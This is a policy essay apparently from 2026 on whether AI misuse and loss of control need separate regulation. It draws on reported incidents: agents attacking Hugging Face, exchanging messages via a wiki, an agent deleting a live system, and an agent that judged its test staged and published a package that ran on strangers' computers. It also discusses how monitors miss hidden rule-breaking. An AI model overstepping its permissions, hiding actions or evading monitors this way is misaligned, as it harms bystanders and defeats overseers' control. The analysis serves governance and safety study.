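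In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) want society to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological risks and military AI, and build defenses against each. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from both criminals and runaway agents, and it doesn't need to know in advance which will attack.

The remaining option is to share institutions but give each risk its own tests and triggers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) advises public bodies that use AI to distinguish at least misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. It also advises them to set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that certain incidents or capabilities automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review, more human oversight or a suspension. A regulator of AI developers could similarly require customer checks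 once a model can guide a beginner through making a toxin, and cut off agents' internet access once they overstep their permissions in more than a set share of tests. Microsoft's December 2026 proposal also combines separate safeguards with shared testing and incident response.

Triggers for loss of control could also depend on how bad an incident is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes three degrees. A deviation is neither severe nor hard to stop, bounded loss of control is severe but can be stopped, and strict loss of control is both severe and hard to stop.

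### Can a capability threshold cover both risks?

A capability threshold works well for ruling out risks, because a model that can't hack can't be misused for hacking or hack on its own. It is less useful for deciding what the developer of a capable model should do, because loss of control also depends on the model's inclinations and opportunities, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

Capability alone doesn't determine misuse risk either. Chan and colleagues say that biosecurity risk also depends on who uses the AI, their intent and expertise, and their access to laboratory tools and materials. They find that AI helps users mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. A rule based on capability therefore also needs to account for people and materials when it addresses misuse, and for the model's inclinations and opportunities when it addresses loss of control.

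In AISI's July tests, one of the seven models took nearly all of the unauthorized actions. But the models differed in ability as well as inclination, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A better test would give equally capable models the same tasks and tools, then count each model's unauthorized actions. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 would suit this test because AISI found them about equally good at hacking.

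If equally capable models overstepped at similar rates, supporters of separate duties would have less reason to want a separate trigger for loss of control. If one model overstepped in 20% of runs and another in 1%, supporters of a single capability threshold would have to explain why both deserve the same treatment. They could reply that a model's inclination to overstep is too hard to measure for a law to rely on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the US research organization RAND, warns that models may behave differently in tests than elsewhere.

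### Krueger's objection to "accident or misuse"

In the blog post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that sorting AI disasters by intent is misleading. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless someone regulates them, because they gain the benefits while other people bear much of the risk. Calling a resulting disaster an accident would excuse developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse would suggest that someone wanted it to happen. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He considers most existential risk from AI "structural," like climate change.

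Several researchers replied that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it sounds as if no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers would make people think developers only need to be more careful, even though competition pushes them to be less careful.

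Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted a way to say whether the people who switched on a system wanted the outcome, because newcomers tend to assume they did. But he agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories. In his example, two countries at war each use an advanced AI system to win, and the systems together kill everyone. The systems did what their operators asked, but neither country was necessarily a "bad actor."

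The Hugging Face attack illustrates Krueger's worry. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it, so sorting by intent classifies it as loss of control. That label describes the agents correctly but leaves out the staff who let the test continue after a real warning. Courts draw a finer distinction. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know of a risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they should have known. A lawyer would therefore ask whether the people who let the test continue in June knew that agents had already reached the internet in May.

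Negligence can also contribute to misuse. A company that leaves model weights on a poorly protected server is careless, even though the thief is the one who means harm. So Krueger's objection supports a duty of care that covers both risks, but it doesn't show that the safeguards should be the same.

### Would a third category help?

Adding "structural risk" as a third category provides a term for competitive pressure, but this helps with only part of the problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that draws on earlier work by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, explains that the other two categories miss complex and indirect effects of technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked, for example, whether a technology forces a choice between safety and performance, or makes competition look winner-take-all.

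Naming structural risk as a category doesn't make anyone responsible for it, and Google DeepMind's plan lists structural risks but sets them aside. DeepMind's category also excludes negligence, because it covers only harm with no single party at fault, and a negligent company is at fault. A list of categories encourages people to put each incident in only one, but the Hugging Face attack involved both misbehaving agents and human errors, and competition may have contributed.

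Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accidents and misuse. An investigator following that advice would ask about incentives after every incident, whatever its category. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a more formal way to do this, borrowed from safety engineering. The analyst draws the whole organization as a set of controllers, from managers down to machines, and asks how each control could fail. For example, someone might give the order to stop a test too late, lift it too soon, or never give it at all. The method can include governance failures, and engineers can use it for attacks as well as accidents.

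Thorough investigations of several dozen incidents would show how much Krueger's objection matters in practice. If ignored warnings and commercial deadlines contributed to most of them, people who sort risks by intent would have to add strong duties for developers. If careful companies had about as many incidents as careless ones, negligence would look less important than the behavior of the models. Public information is not yet sufficient to tell. METR, which studied the Hugging Face attack, said in advance that its review would cover specific questions and would not be a full root-cause investigation, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit that works on threats from new technologies.

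### "Primarily a security story"

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their September 2026 essay as a middle ground between two reactions to the summer's incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw the incidents as an alignment failure that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while many cybersecurity practitioners thought companies had neglected basic precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan call the incidents "primarily a security story." They think safety researchers treat any rogue agent as catastrophic because those researchers assume it could cause an endless list of harms. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify the harms and defend against each one. They rank hacking among the most urgent because an agent can do it alone. A comparison with biology supports this ranking, since someone still has to do the laboratory work to make a pathogen.

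But they don't think ordinary computer security is enough. They want more investment in AI control, meaning methods for limiting and monitoring agents that may misbehave. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They expect an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment. They also want liability for developers whose agents cause harm, and standards for how AI companies organize their safety work. These last two proposals address some of the carelessness that worries Krueger.

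The essay revises some of their earlier views. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they had argued that people could keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions." They now concede that they:

- paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before a model is widely used
- were too confident that companies would take basic precautions
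- made too little of how unevenly AI improves, and so underestimated how quickly it could get better at hacking

Their mistake about companies strengthens the case for legal duties, because a known precaution does no good if developers don't take it. Their mistake about hacking is a bigger problem for their own position, because defending against specific harms works only if someone identifies each harm in time, and they were slow to see this one coming. The journalist Derek Thompson makes a similar point. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he worries that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas and thinks its emergent capabilities justify "extraordinary" intervention.

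Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that dangers have so far appeared gradually. Agents went rogue in public view while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the reaction was fierce. Researchers could test this by forecasting which harmful abilities will appear over the next three years and what warning signs each will have. If serious dangers kept appearing that they had not forecast, Kapoor and Narayanan would have reason to want broader limits on AI agents. If each danger came with a year of visible warning, Thompson would have less reason to ask for extraordinary measures.

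### Is containing an agent the same as controlling it?

An agent can stay inside its barriers and still do something nobody authorized, as AISI's agents did when they used their permitted internet access against real people. Bhushan (2026) describes the problem in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*: "The agent's available capability was simply broader than its intended authority."

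IST made a related argument in December. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) observes that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's escapes. But she argues that methods for detecting loss of control have not kept pace with AI capabilities, and that people can't contain or control what they can't detect.

The summer's events give her a good deal of support. Anthropic found three incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs in July, and the earliest dated from April. By mid-September, Kapoor and Narayanan could list more cases, involving OpenAI's agents, that had only recently come to light, including an attack on a software repository and the use of an old wiki to exchange messages. This also weakens their claim that rogue agents are bad at hiding. The public knows only about agents that someone caught, so the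 known cases can't show how many others went unnoticed.

IST's own August analysis partly supports the security view, though. It found the same three conditions in every incident it studied: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. Developers can change all three without solving alignment. IST also judged that the agents were trying to finish their tasks, or appear to finish them, and had no broader goal. OpenAI's later account showed that some alerts did go off and staff failed to act on them, which complicates the finding about monitoring.

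Verma therefore agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan more than their titles suggest. All three want better monitoring, and none of them thinks existing methods are enough for future agents. Verma and the other two seem to differ mainly in how hopeful they are. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that, with the right investment, control can keep up. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

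Detection is hard even with a fairly accurate monitor. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks, and 100 of those tasks include a hidden attempt to break the rules. A monitor that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks would raise about 10,000 alerts. Only 90 would be real, and the monitor would miss the other ten attempts. Staff who saw more than a hundred false alarms for every real one might start to ignore the alerts.

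Researchers could instruct agents to hide forbidden actions among ordinary work and count how many the monitors catch. Verma would have less reason to worry if monitors kept catching nearly all of them as agents improved, and raised few enough false alarms for staff to check. A falling catch rate would undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about control and strengthen the case for spending more on alignment.

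The experience of the AI Security Institute (AISI) will provide evidence from real tests. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had finished a first round of security changes and was ready to resume most testing. The recovery was quick, but it matters more whether the new arrangements hold with the next generation of models.

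### The misaligned agent as an insider

Unlike a pathogen, a misaligned agent can plan. It may look for a gap in a barrier, hide what it is doing, or try a second route when the first fails. In these respects it is more like a disloyal employee, even if no person intended harm.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used a standard method for profiling hackers to describe an AI agent as a threat actor, and interviewed 14 experts about how to detect one. They profiled two kinds of agent. One is a power-seeking agent that escapes and gathers resources. The other is an agent that an institution has deployed legitimately but that goes beyond what anyone intended. They consider the second more urgent because it requires no new capabilities. In December 2025, for example, an AWS coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted a live system to rebuild it, causing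 a 13-hour outage.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology to break the risk into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It lists five possible motives: curiosity beyond what the agent is allowed to explore, self-preservation, power-seeking, favoritism toward AI, and seeking approval at the expense of the truth.

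That list helps explain why deterrence is weak against a misaligned agent. Fines and prison deter people who value money, freedom or reputation, but an agent may care about none of these. The threat of shutdown might matter to an agent that wants to preserve itself, but the agent might respond by hiding its behavior better. Shah and colleagues want to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for would-be misusers. With a misaligned agent, a developer can rely only on making harm difficult. Deterrence can still work on developers, which is one reason to make them liable.

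The table compares how common security methods would work on an employee who means harm, a misaligned agent and a pathogen.

| Method | Hostile employee | Misaligned agent | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Weak, because a clean record doesn't reveal intentions | Weak, because a new model has little record and may behave differently in tests | Irrelevant to the germ, though it may keep out some attackers |
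| Threat of punishment | Some help | Doubtful for the agent, useful for its developer | None |
| Narrow permissions | Strong | Strong, unless the agent can widen them | None for the germ itself |
| Second approval for risky actions | Helps, unless the two people collude | Helps, unless the reviewer is a model with the same flaw | Helps staff avoid mistakes |
| Records of activity | Help | Help, and may include the agent's written reasoning | Help little, because a missing speck can grow into a new batch |
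| Barriers | Weak, because the employee has a key | Help, but the agent may search for gaps | Strong if they suit the hazard |

Methods that restrict or watch actions carry over best, while those that judge a person's character or frighten them carry over badly. An incident that IST describes shows that an identity check may achieve little. During one test, Mythos 5 found instructions telling developers to install a software package that didn't exist, and it set out to publish one under that name. It needed an account on a public software site, which required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. This slowed the agent while it tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but it then found a free email service and finished registering. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

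This case also shows a limit of the comparison with a hostile employee, who knows that the office is real. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay," but then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. The AWS agent was more like a careless employee than a hostile one. Methods for catching spies are of little use against an agent that openly oversteps, but narrow permissions help in both cases.

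Agents can be harder to watch than employees because they act so quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds. But agents are easier to watch in other ways, because a developer can read much of an agent's reasoning and replay the same situation hundreds of times, which no employer can do with a person. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires or use great skill on trivial goals. They considered unusual working hours an unreliable warning sign because an agent can easily imitate human timing.

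How far regulators should take the insider comparison depends on evidence about whether AI agents conceal their misbehavior. If agents mostly overstep openly, regulators could concentrate on permissions and test design, and misuse and loss of control could share most of their safeguards. If agents behave well only when they expect someone to be watching, regulators would need surprise checks and separate tests for loss of control.

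### How far does the comparison with biology hold?

A comparison can be useful even when the two things differ a lot. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that researchers often use the analogy in ways that don't depend on similarity, such as to show what won't work for AI. A comparison with biology can serve the same purpose. Apart from planning, biology differs from AI in how easily people can copy the dangerous thing, who pays for the work and how well researchers can measure the risk.

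AI models are much easier to copy than nuclear weapons or pathogens. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. Pathogens fall in between, because they multiply by themselves but require laboratory skill to grow and handle. Controls on materials can therefore still stop someone who uses AI to help design a pathogen, but they can't stop a hacking agent, which needs no such materials.

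A frontier model still needs powerful computers to run, and Bollinger and colleagues think the few cloud companies that supply this computing power are the most reliable place to detect a runaway agent. Such monitoring could also catch criminals, which favors a shared system. Monitoring cloud companies would be less useful if capable models could soon run on privately owned machines, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that outside observers already see less when agents run locally.

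The July 2026 US policy on risky pathogen research works largely by withholding federal money. That would mean little to an AI company with its own investors and customers, so a similar review board for AI would need legal powers over private work. Bollinger and colleagues also call steady funding for monitors from outside the industry the most valuable structural change available, because it would let monitors work independently of the companies they watch. Their case would be weaker if monitors paid by developers proved just as willing to publish embarrassing findings.

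Measurement is less mature for AI than for biology, which has decades of records on laboratory infections, though they are incomplete. RAND finds no common framework for loss of control and no clear agreement on which capabilities or warning signs matter most. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), offers a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents on real systems, and IST places the summer's incidents at this level. Level 5 is a fundamental breakdown of the means of control. A scale like this could supply the triggers that a shared regulator needs, if different assessors gave the same incident the same level.

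Measurement could improve faster in AI than in biology, because researchers can rerun an agent's mistake but can't safely rerun an outbreak. Uuk and colleagues recommend observing whether a model deceives people rather than asking it about itself, since it may have memorized the answers.

### One office or two?

Poor measurement makes it harder to decide whether one office should handle both risks. An office that demanded equally strong evidence for each might neglect loss of control. Separate offices could set their own standards, but they would compete for the same specialists. They might also miss conflicts between safeguards, such as when a misuse test gives an agent too much freedom.

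The new American review board for pathogen research will consider accidents and attacks together, so it could provide the closest evidence once it has ruled on some projects. Supporters of separate offices would have a reason to reconsider if the board's decisions show that it regularly identifies conflicts between the two concerns. If it examines attacks in detail but gives accidents little attention, supporters of a shared office would need to explain how theirs would avoid the same problem.
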